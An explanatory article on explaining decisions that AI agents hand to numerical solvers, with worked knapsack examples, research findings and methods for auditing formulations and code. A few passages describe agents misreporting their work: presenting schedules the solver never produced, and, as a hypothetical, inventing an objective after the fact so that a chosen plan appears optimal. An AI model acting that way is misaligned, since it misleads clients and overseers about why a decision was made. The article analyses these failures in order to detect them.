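# Explaining decisions that an AI agent hands to a numerical optimizer

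## How an agent hands a decision to a solver

Mathematical optimization finds the best choice in a precisely described set of choices. Airlines use it to build crew rosters, hospitals to schedule operating rooms and delivery firms to plan routes. Traditionally, specialists in operations research, which applies mathematics to practical decisions, turned a client's problem into equations, ran the software and came back with a plan. AI agents now do some of this work. An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that can write and run code, read files and call other software as well as produce text. An agent planning a week of deliveries may write the task down as a mathematical problem, pass it to a separate program called a *solver*, and act on the result.

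Decisions of this kind are awkward to explain. A dispatcher who sends one van instead of another can usually give a reason, even if it is incomplete. There is no such reason behind a solver's answer, so any explanation has to come from the stated problem, the numbers and the computation that produced it.

### The parts of an optimization problem

The *decision variables* represent the choices still to be made, such as how many trucks to hire or whether to do a certain job. The *objective* is the quantity the solver maximizes or minimizes. A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet. The *data* are the numbers in the objective and constraints, such as costs, hours and capacities. Together, these make up the *formulation*. A solution is *feasible* if it meets every constraint, and *optimal* if it is feasible and no other feasible solution has a better objective value.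 There can be several optimal solutions.

In a *linear problem*, the objective and the constraints only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add the results, and the variables can take fractional values. Solvers handle very large linear problems quickly. An *integer problem* requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, often 1 or 0 for yes or no, which generally makes it much harder to solve. Rounding a fractional answer may break a constraint or miss the best combination, and the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no choice, so forty choices allow more than a trillion combinations.

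### A crew with ten hours

Suppose a repair crew has ten working hours and four possible jobs, and an unfinished job earns nothing.

| Job | Hours | Value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (hospital generator) | 6 | 66 | 11 |
| B (office) | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| C (office) | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| D (school) | 4 | 32 | 8 |

Give each job a variable that equals 1 if the crew does the job and 0 if it doesn't. The formulation is then:

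maximize 66a + 50b + 50c + 32d

subject to 6a + 5b + 5c + 4d ≤ 10, with each of a, b, c and d equal to 0 or 1.

This is a knapsack problem, in which you choose what to pack, given each item's weight and value, without overloading the bag. Four yes-or-no choices give 16 selections. Seven of them need more than ten hours, so the other nine are feasible.

| Selection | Hours | Total value |
|---|---|---|
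| B and C | 10 | 100 |
| A and D | 10 | 98 |
| B and D | 9 | 82 |
| C and D | 9 | 82 |
| A | 6 | 66 |
| B | 5 | 50 |
| C | 5 | 50 |
| D | 4 | 32 |
| No job | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is jobs B and C, with a total value of 100. The plan leaves out job A, the hospital generator, although A has the highest value and the highest value per hour, so neither ranking explains the result. A takes six hours and leaves the crew only four. Neither five-hour job fits in that time, so the best job to add is the school, for a total of 98. Someone who ranked the jobs and worked down the list would choose A and the school.

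Listing every selection soon becomes impractical, so solvers for integer problems mostly rely on *branch and bound*. The method starts from the *linear relaxation*, an easier version of the problem that allows fractions where the original demands whole numbers. For the crew, the best relaxed plan does all of A and four-fifths of B, for 66 + 40 = 106. Every whole-number selection is also available in the relaxed problem, so none can be worth more than 106. The method then splits the problem into cases, such as plans with A and plans without it, and computes a bound for each. Without A, the best relaxed plan is B and C. It contains no fractions, so that case is finished and 100 becomes the best total so far. With A, the bound is still 106, so the solver has to examine the case further. Neither B nor C fits alongside A, which leaves D, for a total of 98. No remaining case can exceed 100, which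 proves that B and C are optimal. On larger problems, much of the saving comes from discarding a whole case, without looking inside it, whenever its bound is no better than the best solution so far.

### From the request to the action

People decide what to ask for and give the agent a *request* in ordinary language, such as "send the crew where it will do the most good today". Turning this into a formulation, here a knapsack problem, takes further decisions, which the agent usually makes. In this example, they include treating ten hours as a hard limit with no overtime, giving half a repair no value, and adding up the values of separate jobs. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the language model first writes out the sets, known parameters, variables, objective and constraints as a separate record, which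 it can revise as it develops the code. Such a record helps whoever has to explain the decision later, because it preserves how the agent interpreted the request.

Sometimes the agent also supplies the objective. In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 frontier models 31 tasks from paid industrial projects. In 26.4% of the tasks, the agents guided their choices by a score they had designed themselves instead of the client's full objective. Human experts on the same projects did this in 38.7% of the tasks, so it isn't necessarily a mistake, and a good substitute can guide the search when a problem is too complex to solve directly. But the agent is then optimizing a slightly different quantity from the one the client specified.

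The data come from files, from people and sometimes from the agent's own estimates. Someone or something had to assign the 66 to the hospital generator, and the result depends on that number as much as on the crew's hours. Wang and colleagues let their agents question a simulated client at any point. Depending on the model, between 86.7% and 98.3% of the questions came before the agent had written any solver code, so after that the agents mostly worked with the information they already had.

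While the solver runs, neither the people nor the language model makes any further choices. The answer depends on the formulation, the solver's settings (such as a time limit) and the order in which it happens to search. Ordinary software around the solver usually controls part of the process too. In the arrangement Luo and colleagues describe, the language model writes the code, the environment executes it, and a controlling program determines which results go back to the model and when the work stops.

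An agent may also skip the solver. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, agents called a general-purpose solver in 78.0% of tasks, compared with 93.5% for the experts. The agents more often built plans step by step with a rule, such as taking the best-looking item first (29.6% of tasks, compared with 19.4% for the experts), though some plans combined a rule with a solver. Such a rule gives A and D on the crew's problem. So it is worth checking that a solver ran before telling the hospital that the plan was the best possible.

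The solver returns the values a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, d = 0. The agent or a script has to turn these into "send the crew to the two offices". Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, found that agents working from raw solver output occasionally misread the variables and presented a plausible schedule that the solver had not produced. Once the plan is in words, the agent dispatches the crew itself, or a person reviews the plan first and approves, changes or rejects it.

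Real projects seldom go through this chain only once. In *Intelligent Mathematical Programming Software*, Chinneck and Greenberg (1999) drew it as a loop in which people compare the results with the original problem and go back to the formulation or the data if a result surprises them.

### An agent that edits a school timetable

Drossman and colleagues built an agent that repeats this loop in conversation. They used a simplified version of a real problem in the San Francisco school district, with ten schools, 5,857 students and three permitted start times (7:50, 8:40 and 9:30). The formulation has a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a school with a time, and a constraint that gives every school exactly one time. The objective minimizes a weighted sum of two quantities: the largest number of students who start at the same time, which is a proxy for the cost of buses, and the average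 number of minutes by which schools move from their current start times. In the first schedule, 2,565 students started at 7:50 and the average move was 8.5 minutes.

In the most structured version of the agent, the language model can edit this formulation only through four tools. One fixes or forbids a start time for a school, one changes the weight on either part of the objective, one puts an upper limit on either part, and one removes an earlier constraint. The model is restricted to these tools because agents that wrote free-form code sometimes broke the formulation in ways their users could not spot. After each edit, the language model gets a summary of the current formulation. A separate call runs the solver, and a script converts the output into a readable timetable.

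In one exchange, a second language model played the principal of Everett Middle School, who wanted to keep Everett at 9:30 but asked whether the average change across the district could come down a bit. The principal gave no number, so the agent tried a limit of 16 minutes, following its instructions to make any such limit tight enough to rule out the current schedule. The solver found no schedule that met both conditions. The agent reported this and offered to loosen the limit or try Everett at 8:40.

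The school data confirm what the agent said. Everett currently starts at 8:00, so a 9:30 start moves it by 90 minutes. The other nine schools, each at its nearest permitted time, move by 75 minutes in total. The total for all ten schools is 165 minutes, an average of 16.5, and no schedule with Everett at 9:30 can have a lower average. The principal chose the 9:30 start and the agent chose the 16-minute limit, and an honest account of the failed run would distinguish the two choices.

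Requests also change during the conversation. Drossman and colleagues ran the agent against 436 simulated stakeholders, each with hidden preferences. The agent reached the stakeholder's best available schedule in 16.7% of cases after one exchange and in 65.1% after a full conversation. Much of the gain came from stakeholders discovering what mattered to them once they saw a concrete timetable. The formulation behind the final schedule can therefore differ a good deal from the one the first message suggested, and an explanation has to describe the final formulation.

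A plain chatbot with no special prompt or tools reached 31.4%, and it often tried schedules one by one instead of posing an optimization problem. That works tolerably well with only 59,049 possible schedules, but it would not work for a district with hundreds of schools. These figures come from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and the gap was already smaller with GPT-5 (44.7% for the plain chatbot against 63.3%), so they are a poor guide to what the best agents can do in late 2026. The division of labour between language model, tools and solver is more durable than these scores.

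### From post-solution analysis to explainable optimization

Researchers were trying to explain solvers' answers long before AI agents existed. In operations research this work was called post-solution analysis, and Greenberg (1997), in *An Annotated Bibliography on Post-solution Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming*, collected what had appeared on it for integer problems since a 1977 survey. Greenberg also wrote ANALYZE, a program for questioning a linear problem and its solution. *The ANALYZE rulebase for supporting LP analysis* (1996) separates "What if?", which asks how the solution moves when something changes, from "Why?", which asks why a value is what it is and not something else, and describes "Why?" as the more frequent question. By 1999 Chinneck and Greenberg thought the bottleneck was often no longer computing a solution but understanding and communicating models. All of this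 mainly served analysts, but a line of work that began in 2021 addressed the people affected by the decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*, by Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, considered the much-debated right to an explanation in European data-protection rules. In its example, a patient asks "Why can't I be seen next month?", and the answer is computed as the smallest change to the patient's own data that would have led to the earlier appointment. Kurtz (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, extended the approach to linear problems and could still list only a few works on explaining optimization decisions. In *Explainable Optimization*, Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (June 2026) called for a field of that name. They argue that open access to the equations is not an explanation. A shadow price, the rate at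 which the best objective value changes as a constraint's limit loosens, is useful to an analyst but tells a nurse very little about why she got the night shift. The people who own, run, oversee or live with such a system each need something different from it.

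## What makes an explanation of a solver's choice faithful

Suppose the hospital's manager asks why the repair crew went to two offices while the generator stayed broken. The agent could describe how the solver searched, say that no other plan scores higher, or say that someone decided a half-finished repair has no value. All three replies are true, but they answer different questions, and it's easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

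An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly states what the decision depended on. Such an explanation can be tested because it predicts how the decision would change if those things changed. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, so a listener's approval is weak evidence that it is right. *Unpacking Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on what makes optimal plans easy to grasp, notes that people favour plans they can mentally simulate or justify, even when this means giving up a better plan they can't follow.

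### Three questions about one decision

The reason the agent posed this problem lies in the request, the data and the choices the agent made when it turned them into a formulation, such as the hard ten-hour limit. The solver's output does not explain it. Aydın and colleagues give the example of a patient whose operation moves because a trauma case needs the only available anaesthetist. The hospital's clinical priority rule was part of the problem before any solver ran, so the patient should learn that the hospital was following that rule and why it is defensible, as well as which resource ran out.

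The question *Why is this solution the best one for that problem?* takes the formulation as given. The review *Interpretable Optimization* (2025) identifies answering it as the main difficulty. People can read the model because people wrote every variable and equation, but they can't see how those elements lead to the solution. Engineers planning a power grid may understand all the physics in their model and still be unable to tell from the finished plan which new lines relieve congestion and which serve renewable generation.

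The question *How did the program reach the solution?* is about the computation, and a programmer who suspects a bug has good reason to ask it.

The usual kinds of explanation divide among these questions as follows.

| Kind of answer | Example for the crew | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search trace | "The solver split the problem on A, found 100 without it and then 98 with it." | How the program reached the solution |
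| Proof of optimality | "No plan without A exceeds 100, and no plan with A exceeds 98." | Why the solution is best, against every alternative at once |
| Contrast with a foil | "The hospital and the school together are worth 98, the two offices 100." | Why the solution is better than one named alternative |
| Counterfactual | "With an eleventh hour, the crew would have gone to the hospital." | What would have made a different solution best |
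| Story told afterwards | "The crew went for quick wins." | Nothing, until someone tests it |

None of them explains why the agent posed this problem. A story could try to, but it would need evidence from outside the solver.

The first expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to specialist problems, explained a conclusion with a trace, a list of the rules that had led to it. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) report in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that a major weakness of these traces was that they lacked information about the system's goals and overall strategy. Solver traces have the further problem of length, since a delivery route may take thousands of steps to compute and, as Aydın and colleagues point out, nobody can follow them all mentally.

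A proof of optimality at least addresses the right question, but it is rarely easy to understand. Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2023) give a few exceptions in *A Framework for Data-driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*. If the task is to buy the ten cheapest items on a list, the price of the tenth cheapest is enough to show which items to take. They argue that for most problems the proof is about as hard to understand as the solution. The crew's proof fits in one line only because there are just four jobs.

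Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactuals, which have the form "had this been true, that would have happened". Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, require more of a contrastive explanation. It must explain both why the actual outcome occurred and why the foil didn't, in matching terms, and state the shared background once. For the crew, the shared background is the ten-hour limit. Within that limit, job B leaves five hours, which C fills, while job A leaves four hours, in which only D fits.

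### When "it was optimal" is an explanation

Two lines of thought in the philosophy of science suggest that "because it was optimal" can be a real explanation under certain conditions, even though it can sound like a refusal to answer.

An explanation starts from the question being asked. Aydın and colleagues adopt the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that explanations are answers that depend on context. Khalifa, another philosopher who holds that explanations are contrastive, gives the example of Jane, who did well in chemistry. Explaining why Jane did well rather than John requires a different answer from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. According to Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, such an explanation has to cite a cause that made the difference between what happened and the alternative. In one of his examples, the philosopher David Lewis visited Monash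 University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford didn't send one too.

The same standard rules out some true statements about the crew. "Job B fits into ten hours" doesn't explain why the crew did B rather than A, because A fits into ten hours as well. The crew chose B over A because of how much time each job leaves for other jobs. It chose B over D, the school, because B has a higher value. Replacing B with D would save an hour, but no other job fits into that hour, and the total would drop from 100 to 82.

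An optimal plan scores at least as well as any feasible foil the hospital's manager has in mind. But "it was optimal" doesn't show how the two plans compare, and the manager needs that comparison worked out for the explanation to be useful.

The other line of thought concerns processes that would have reached the same result by many routes. *Equilibrium explanation* (Sober, 1983) discusses why so many species have about as many males as females. The biologist Ronald Fisher had argued that when either sex is rarer, parents who produce more of it tend to have more grandchildren, so the ratio moves back towards one to one. This argument explains the ratio by showing that a wide range of histories would have led to it, without tracing the history of any population.

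Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, applies this idea to models in which evolution finds the best available strategy. Rice adds that showing a strategy is the best one doesn't explain why it occurs unless there is also a reason to expect the process to arrive at it. In biology that reason usually rests on idealizations such as an infinite population, and the models' predictions match observations only approximately. One model Rice discusses gives 41 minutes as the optimal mating time for dung flies, while the observed average is 36.

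A solver that uses branch and bound can choose a plan because it is optimal. It never discards a plan that could beat the best one found so far, so if the program is correct and runs to the end, it can't return an inferior plan. An agent that simply picks the best-looking job first has no such guarantee. Even if it happens to find the optimal plan, it didn't choose that plan because it was optimal.

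### Whether the search is the real cause

One objection is that a computation produced the plan, so the computation must explain it. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whom Rice discusses, holds a general view of this kind. We can explain why a ball came to rest at the bottom of a basin without knowing where on the rim it started. Strevens thinks this explanation still works by giving a little information about the ball's causal history, and that a deeper explanation would describe the mechanism.

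Branch and bound, as before, starts from the bound of 106 on the crew's problem and splits the problem on job A. A solver based on *dynamic programming* instead builds a table of the best total for each number of hours, adding one job at a time. With only A available, the best ten-hour plan is A, worth 66. Adding B doesn't change that plan, since A and B together need 11 hours. Adding C makes it possible to do B and C, worth 100. Adding D makes it possible to do A and D, but they are worth 98, less than the 100 for B and C.

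The second solver never computes 106, and for two of its four rounds its best ten-hour plan is job A alone. Both solvers still return jobs B and C, because no other plan is worth 100. An explanation based on either solver's trace would be full of details that didn't affect where the crew went. Giving the crew another hour, unlike switching solvers, changes the plan.

Rice similarly replies to Strevens that describing the actual path can hide the fact that the path didn't matter. Potochnik's *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* illustrates this with a cup of coffee that is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because it has stood for hours in a room at 70 degrees. The explanation can leave out the coffee's original temperature and the details of its cooling. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as a causal explanation. James Woodward and Jaakko Kuorikoski think it does, since changing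 the room's temperature would change the coffee's. Someone explaining a solver's choice doesn't have to settle that dispute, because on either view the explanation identifies what the result depends on.

The reply holds only if there is a single best plan and the solver finished. If several plans tie for best, or a time limit stops the search early, the order of the search may determine which plan the solver returns, and a faithful explanation has to include that.

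### Objectives chosen after the fact

A more serious difficulty is that any feasible set of yes-or-no choices is optimal for some objective. Suppose an agent has already sent the crew to the hospital and the school and wants to justify this. It can give +1 to each chosen job and −1 to each of the others:

maximize a − b − c + d

Jobs A and D together score 2. Every other selection drops a chosen job, adds a rejected one, or both, and so scores at least a point less, which makes A and D the unique optimum. The same method works for any feasible selection, including selecting no jobs. An agent could write such an objective in seconds and run a solver on it, and the solution would be correctly logged as optimal.

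Knowing that a plan is optimal for *some* objective doesn't tell us why the agent chose it. Aigner and colleagues warn of a similar problem with explaining routes by their features. The explanation "the route uses a road that leaves the starting point" fits every possible route perfectly but has no significance.

Optimality explains a choice only if people or the agent chose the objective independently of the answer. A dated record showing the formulation before the solver ran is good evidence of this, but it can't be a strict requirement because people often have good reasons to revise a formulation after a surprising result. If the first plan leaves a hospital without backup power, someone may realize that the value of 66 left out the danger to patients. That reason would have been just as good before anyone saw the plan, and it applies to other hospitals on other days. The +1 and −1 scores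 have no such justification. A formulation written to defend B and C would keep the crew at the two offices even if it had time for all four jobs.

### Testing an explanation by solving again

Lipton observes that the ideal way to find out what made a difference would be to compare a case with itself in a world where things had turned out otherwise. Nobody can observe such a world, so people compare similar cases instead. With a solver, you can come close to the ideal comparison by keeping the formulation, changing one number and running the solver again.

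A practical test of faithfulness is to use the explanation to predict what would happen if the data were different, then change the data, solve again and see whether the prediction holds.

The explanation "the crew skipped A because it earns little per hour" is plausible but false, because A earns 11 per hour, the most of any job. Someone who hasn't seen the hourly figures can still use the test to find the error. Giving the crew an eleventh hour doesn't change what any job earns per hour, so if the explanation were true, A should stay out of the plan. But when the solver runs again with 11 hours, the best plan is A with one of the offices, which earns 116.

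The rival explanation is that A leaves four hours, in which only D fits. With 11 hours, A would leave five, which is enough for an office, so A should enter the plan if this explanation is right, and it does.

A change to the problem tests an explanation better when the competing explanations imply different results. Raising A's value is a poor test because the false explanation also implies, correctly, that A would get in if it paid more. At a value of 69, A and the school are worth 101 and beat the two offices, so anyone who tried only that change would have confirmed a false explanation. A better test is to give the crew 11 hours and cut A's value to 51. A then earns 8.50 per hour, less than either office, but it still enters the plan because A and an office are worth 101.

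An explanation can also be right about one case but misleading about others. Potochnik argues that a good explanation conveys both a dependence and its scope, meaning the range of circumstances in which the dependence holds. "The crew didn't have enough time for A" passes the test at 11 hours. But at 14 hours, A is left out again even though the crew has more time, because B, C and D take exactly 14 hours and are worth 132, while A with one office is still worth 116. The longer explanation holds up better because it compares A plus the best use of the remaining time with the best plan without A.

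Solving the problem again can test an explanation of why a solution is best for a given formulation, but not why the agent chose that formulation. Testing that requires changing the request or the files, running the agent again from the start, and checking whether it writes a different problem. This takes several attempts because agents' output varies between runs. A language model's own account of its reasoning can't replace this test.

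### Letting the solver choose only readable rules

Another approach is to restrict the decision in advance so that it always follows a rule people can read. Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, distinguish two properties. A method is *explainable* if someone can give an easily understood justification once the solution is known. It is *interpretable* if an easily understood rule leads from the data to the solution, so that people can work out the decision themselves. They admit that "easily understood" is subjective. A specialist might count a standard algorithm for linear problems as such a rule.

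This method suits problems that recur with different data. It takes a set of past or expected cases and selects a few complete solutions, usually two or four, and a decision tree that assigns one of them to each case. Each question in the tree compares one number in the data with a threshold. The method chooses the solutions and the questions together to get the best total result over all the cases.

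For crews with 10 to 14 hours, such a rule might read: "With fewer than 11 hours, do the two offices. Otherwise, do the hospital and office B." Anyone can apply it, and it matches the best possible total at 10, 11, 12 and 13 hours. At 14 hours it gives 116 instead of 132, about 12% less.

Quoting the rule is a faithful explanation when the rule itself makes the decision. When an unrestricted solver makes the decision and the tree only imitates it, the tree gives a false account wherever the two disagree. *Interpretable Optimization* recommends simplified models of this kind as a complement to the original problem, and they can be helpful. Even when the rule makes the decision, people can still ask why that rule was chosen over another. Goerigk and Hartisch explicitly don't claim that the procedure for finding the rule is explainable or interpretable.

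They put the loss from using a readable rule at "only a few percentage points", but this compares the tree with an unrestricted choice among the same number of solutions, so it leaves out what is lost by having only two or four solutions to choose from. Their experiment with Chicago traffic includes that loss. It used 4,363 snapshots of travel speeds, half to build the rules and half to test them, for 100 pairs of starting points and destinations. On their scale, 0% means always taking the one fixed route that was best on average, and 100% means computing the best route afresh for every snapshot. Trees with four routes scored 17.6% on the test snapshots and trees with two scored 12.1%, so the rules gave up most of what a solver could gain by adapting to the traffic. The scale measures a share of that gain, so it doesn't show how many minutes a driver would lose.

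The rules that people would find most natural did worst. When the trees could use only the day and the time, four routes scored 2.7%. Traffic was too volatile for "before 7am" and "after 7am" to be very informative. The better rules mostly used the speed on a particular street, often one along the shore of Lake Michigan.

Later work loosens or strengthens these rules. The tree in *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) picks a description that the solution should match, not a complete solution, so there is more room to optimize. *Towards Robust Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten, 2024) builds trees that are more reliable when the data are slightly wrong.

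Aigner and colleagues instead build explanation into the objective. Their solver balances the usual objective against how far a solution departs from those used in similar past situations. A planner can then defend a decision by precedent: "conditions were like this on these five days, and we did much the same". This explanation is faithful because resemblance to past solutions affected the choice, which isn't true of a precedent looked up afterwards, but it doesn't explain what made the earlier solutions good.

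Making a route more similar to past routes raised its cost by widely varying amounts. On an artificial road network of two grids joined by three bridges, the ordinary optimal route already scored about 0.7 for similarity, where 1 means as close to the past routes as possible. Getting above 0.9 raised the route's cost by around 20%. On Chicago's roads, the optimal route started at about 0.75, and reaching 1 raised the cost by less than 3%. The past routes in these experiments were themselves shortest routes that a computer had calculated for earlier traffic, which probably kept the increases smaller. The increase might be larger for an organization whose staff had made the earlier decisions by habit.

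Following precedent can also repeat past unfairness. Aigner and colleagues give the example of shift planning, where the same staff might keep getting the unpopular shifts because they had them before. They suggest giving such precedents a negative weight, so that the solver moves away from them.

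## Checking the problem the agent gave the solver

Changing one number and solving again tests an explanation against the formulation, but it can't show that the formulation is wrong. Suppose the hospital job takes five hours but the agent typed six. The explanation "job A leaves only four hours, and only the school fits in four" would still pass, because every run would contain the same mistake. With the correct figure, the crew could do the hospital and an office in ten hours, for a total of 116, so the two offices would no longer be the best plan.

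So before explaining why the offices won, someone has to check that the solver received the problem people wanted solved.

### The audit record

The check depends on documents that are easy to save while the agent works and hard to reconstruct later:

- the request in people's own words, with any later questions and answers
- the formulation, including the assumptions the agent made
- the code, and the complete problem as the solver received it, with all the numbers filled in
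- the data files, with a date or version, and any figures the agent calculated from them
- the solver's version and settings, and the language model and software that ran it
- the solver's raw output, and the script that turned it into words
- every revision, including failed attempts, with the reason for it and who asked for it

An outdated data file can lead to a bad decision without any visible error in the equations. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors in formulations written by language models, gives the example of a transport model whose code reads shipping costs from an earlier scenario. The code runs normally, and the solver finds the cheapest plan for the wrong costs. Output can also be out of date, as when a program that rebuilds its plan every few hours solves the new problem correctly but reports values from the previous run.

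The software around the language model belongs in the record because it can change the result substantially. Wang and colleagues ran three models on the same tasks under Claude Code and under Codex, two programs that let a language model write and run code. Switching from Claude Code to Codex raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions that met every requirement from 84.5% to 92.9%, but lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's share from 62.6% to 36.8%.

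*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes an agent that keeps much of such a record. Before modelling starts, the agent interviews the user one question at a time, then summarizes the objective, variables, constraints and parameters so that the user can correct them. It can also save the code, the exact problem given to the solver, a session file and a compact description of the formulation. Ordinary software can turn that description into code for any of five solvers without calling a language model again. But a language model writes the description, so someone still has to compare it with the code that ran.

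### Comparing the request with the formulation

Li and colleagues check the agent's work by comparing the request with the formulation and then the formulation with the code. They count the work as correct only if both pairs match. Making the comparisons separately shows whether to correct the formulation or the code. If the formulation is wrong and the code follows it exactly, debugging the code won't help.

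The simplest error is a reversed sign. If a power company wants to meet demand as cheaply as possible but the formulation maximizes cost, the solver returns a very expensive plan that still meets every constraint. Other errors come from changing a word or two, as when "exactly two" becomes "at most two". If "balance the workload as far as possible" becomes a rule that every production line must carry the same load, the factory loses output to satisfy it.

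*OptArgus* sorts such errors into 83 types, of which 18 concern the objective, 18 the variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the code. A different way of writing the same problem doesn't count as an error. For example, some solvers can only minimize, so code often maximizes a total by minimizing its negative.

Attaching a quotation from the request to every part of the formulation can make this comparison easier. *COOPA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this for each parameter, variable, constraint and objective. A reviewer can then check the formulation line by line without rereading the whole request each time.

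Their own example shows that a formulation can quote the right sentence from the request and still be wrong. A factory has five workers and five assembly stations, and each worker has a different speed at each station. The request is to "maximize the overall production capacity" of the line. The agent's first formulation quoted that sentence but maximized the sum of the five stations' speeds. An assembly line can only go as fast as its slowest station, so the agent should have maximized the lowest of the five speeds.

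The wrong objective happens to give the right plan here. In the assignment with the highest sum, 28, the slowest station handles 5 pieces a minute, and no assignment can do better than that, so a manager who only watched the line would see nothing wrong. But if worker E speeds up at the second station from 7 pieces a minute to 9, the assignment with the highest sum, now 29, puts worker C on the third station at 3 pieces a minute, which slows the whole line from 5 to 3.

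The agent caught this mistake by scoring its own work. It gave the objective 30 out of 100, wrote two more candidates, and selected the one whose weakest part had the highest score. Across all the tests in *COOPA*, choosing by these scores instead of keeping the first candidate turned a wrong answer into a right one 181 times and a right answer into a wrong one 95 times. The scores are useful for deciding where a person should look first, but they can't replace that person's review.

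Quotations can't reveal a constraint that the request never mentions. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that had to find the greatest flow of water through a network of reservoirs. The model left out the rule that the water entering an intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it, because nobody had stated this obvious rule. When the researchers told the model to treat the task as a standard maximum-flow problem, it included the rule.

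Their system checks for such omissions by translating the finished formulation back into words. One language-model agent writes this description, and another compares it with the structure it infers from the request. Two more agents put the solution into words and check whether it makes sense, which could catch a reservoir that releases more water than it receives. A model could misread the request in the same way each time, so the people who made the request should also see the description of the formulation.

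For the crew, it might read: "Choose the jobs with the greatest total value. The crew can work at most ten hours. A half-finished job is worth nothing. No job has to be done today." The hospital's manager may well accept the arithmetic but object to the last sentence.

### Comparing the formulation with the code

A correct formulation doesn't help if part of it never reaches the solver. One example in *OptArgus* is a stock-planning problem in which each period's stock must equal the previous stock plus production minus demand. The code creates variables for stock and production but never adds this constraint, so the plan can include stock that was never produced. The written formulation looks fine, the program runs, and the solver reports an optimal plan.

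Searching the code for the right words isn't enough to find this. Wang and colleagues used a language model to review some of the submitted programs, and their instructions are a good guide for human reviewers too. A rule counts only if it is active in the code that runs, so comments don't count, and neither does a correct function that nothing calls. In a task about moving hire bikes between stations, costs should count for 2% less with each passing hour. A program that applies this discount only when it scores the finished plan fails the review, because the discount didn't affect which plan the solver chose. The model has to quote the relevant lines for each verdict and answer "uncertain" if it can't trace them.

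Trying to break a rule is often a quicker check. For example, a reviewer can fix the variables so that the crew does all four jobs, which takes 20 hours, and run the solver. If the solver reports this plan as feasible, the ten-hour limit is missing from the code.

Another safeguard is a separate program that checks the final plan against the original requirements and data, without using the agent's code. Wang and colleagues wrote one for every task and kept it hidden from the agents. Such a program can detect a plan that breaks the requirements, but not one the agent restricted more than the requirements did. If customers may receive goods from several warehouses and the agent allows only one, the plan will pass the check and the customer will pay more than necessary.

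### Why the right total proves little

Researchers commonly test these agents by comparing the optimal value with a known answer, and they count the formulation as correct if the two match. But a formulation with an error can still produce the right value. For example, leaving out a constraint doesn't change the optimal value if the best plan found without it satisfies it anyway.

Suppose the request in the crew's problem also requires the crew to do exactly two jobs, and rules out doing both the hospital and the school. The best plan is still to do the two offices, worth 100. None of the errors in the table changes that plan or its value.

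| Error | Change that reveals it | Result with the error | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exactly two jobs" becomes "at most two" | The crew has 8 hours | Hospital only, worth 66 | No feasible plan |
| The code leaves out the rule about the hospital and the school | Office B cancels | Hospital and school, worth 98 | Office C and school, worth 82 |

A sign error can go unnoticed in the same way. In the original problem, without the two extra rules, entering the school's value as −32 instead of 32 doesn't change the ten-hour plan, which leaves the school out anyway. With 14 hours, the faulty formulation gives 116 instead of 132.

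Li and colleagues measured how often an attempt reaches the correct value but still contains an error. They gave thirteen language models 484 problems for which experts had confirmed a correct formulation and correct code, and the experts labeled the resulting 6,292 attempts. Of the 4,788 attempts that reached the correct value, 580 (about 12%) contained an error. The rate was 31.1% (110 of 354) for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained to write formulations, and 1.0% (4 of 388) for MiniMax-M2.5.

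These figures probably overstate how often the best current models would make errors on similar problems. The study left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro because the problems were too easy for them to produce enough errors to study, although such models can still fail on harder ones. The kinds of error may be more informative than the rates. The experts found errors in the variables in 1,126 attempts and in the constraints in 571, but in the objective in only 92. A typical variable error allows fractions where only whole numbers make sense, so a plan can call for 2.4 truck trips. Such an error can also go unnoticed because it doesn't always change the result. With an 11-hour day, for example, the crew's best total is 116 whether or not the formulation allows fractions of a job.

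Li and colleagues also built OptArgus, an automatic checker in which specialized language-model agents examine the objective, variables, constraints and code. They compared it with a single prompt to the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.2. On the 484 correct examples, OptArgus raised a false alarm in about 15% of cases and the single prompt in about 52%. The researchers then planted one known error in each of 1,266 examples. OptArgus identified the error's broad family on the first attempt 76.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the single prompt, and its exact type 40.3% of the time, compared with 33.9%. On the 6,292 real attempts, they measured how well each method told faulty work from correct work using F1, a score that is lowered by both missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. OptArgus scored 0.617 and the single prompt 0.521.

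So a checker like this is worth running, but a clean report from it is fairly weak evidence. Li and colleagues describe it as an aid, not a certificate of correctness.

### Errors in paid projects

Textbook problems state nearly everything the agent needs, but the tasks that Wang and colleagues took from paid projects worth $3.68 million in total keep the clients' original wording and leave some facts for the agent to ask about. Each of eleven models attempted every task five times. The share of submissions that met every requirement ranged from 45.16% for Hy3 to 88.39% for Grok 4.6.

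The feasible plans were about as good as the experts' plans, with average scores between 96.9% and 101.0% of the expert level. This suggests that the main difficulty was meeting all of the client's rules. The averages can't be used to rank the models' skill at optimization, because each model's average covers only the tasks for which it produced a feasible plan.

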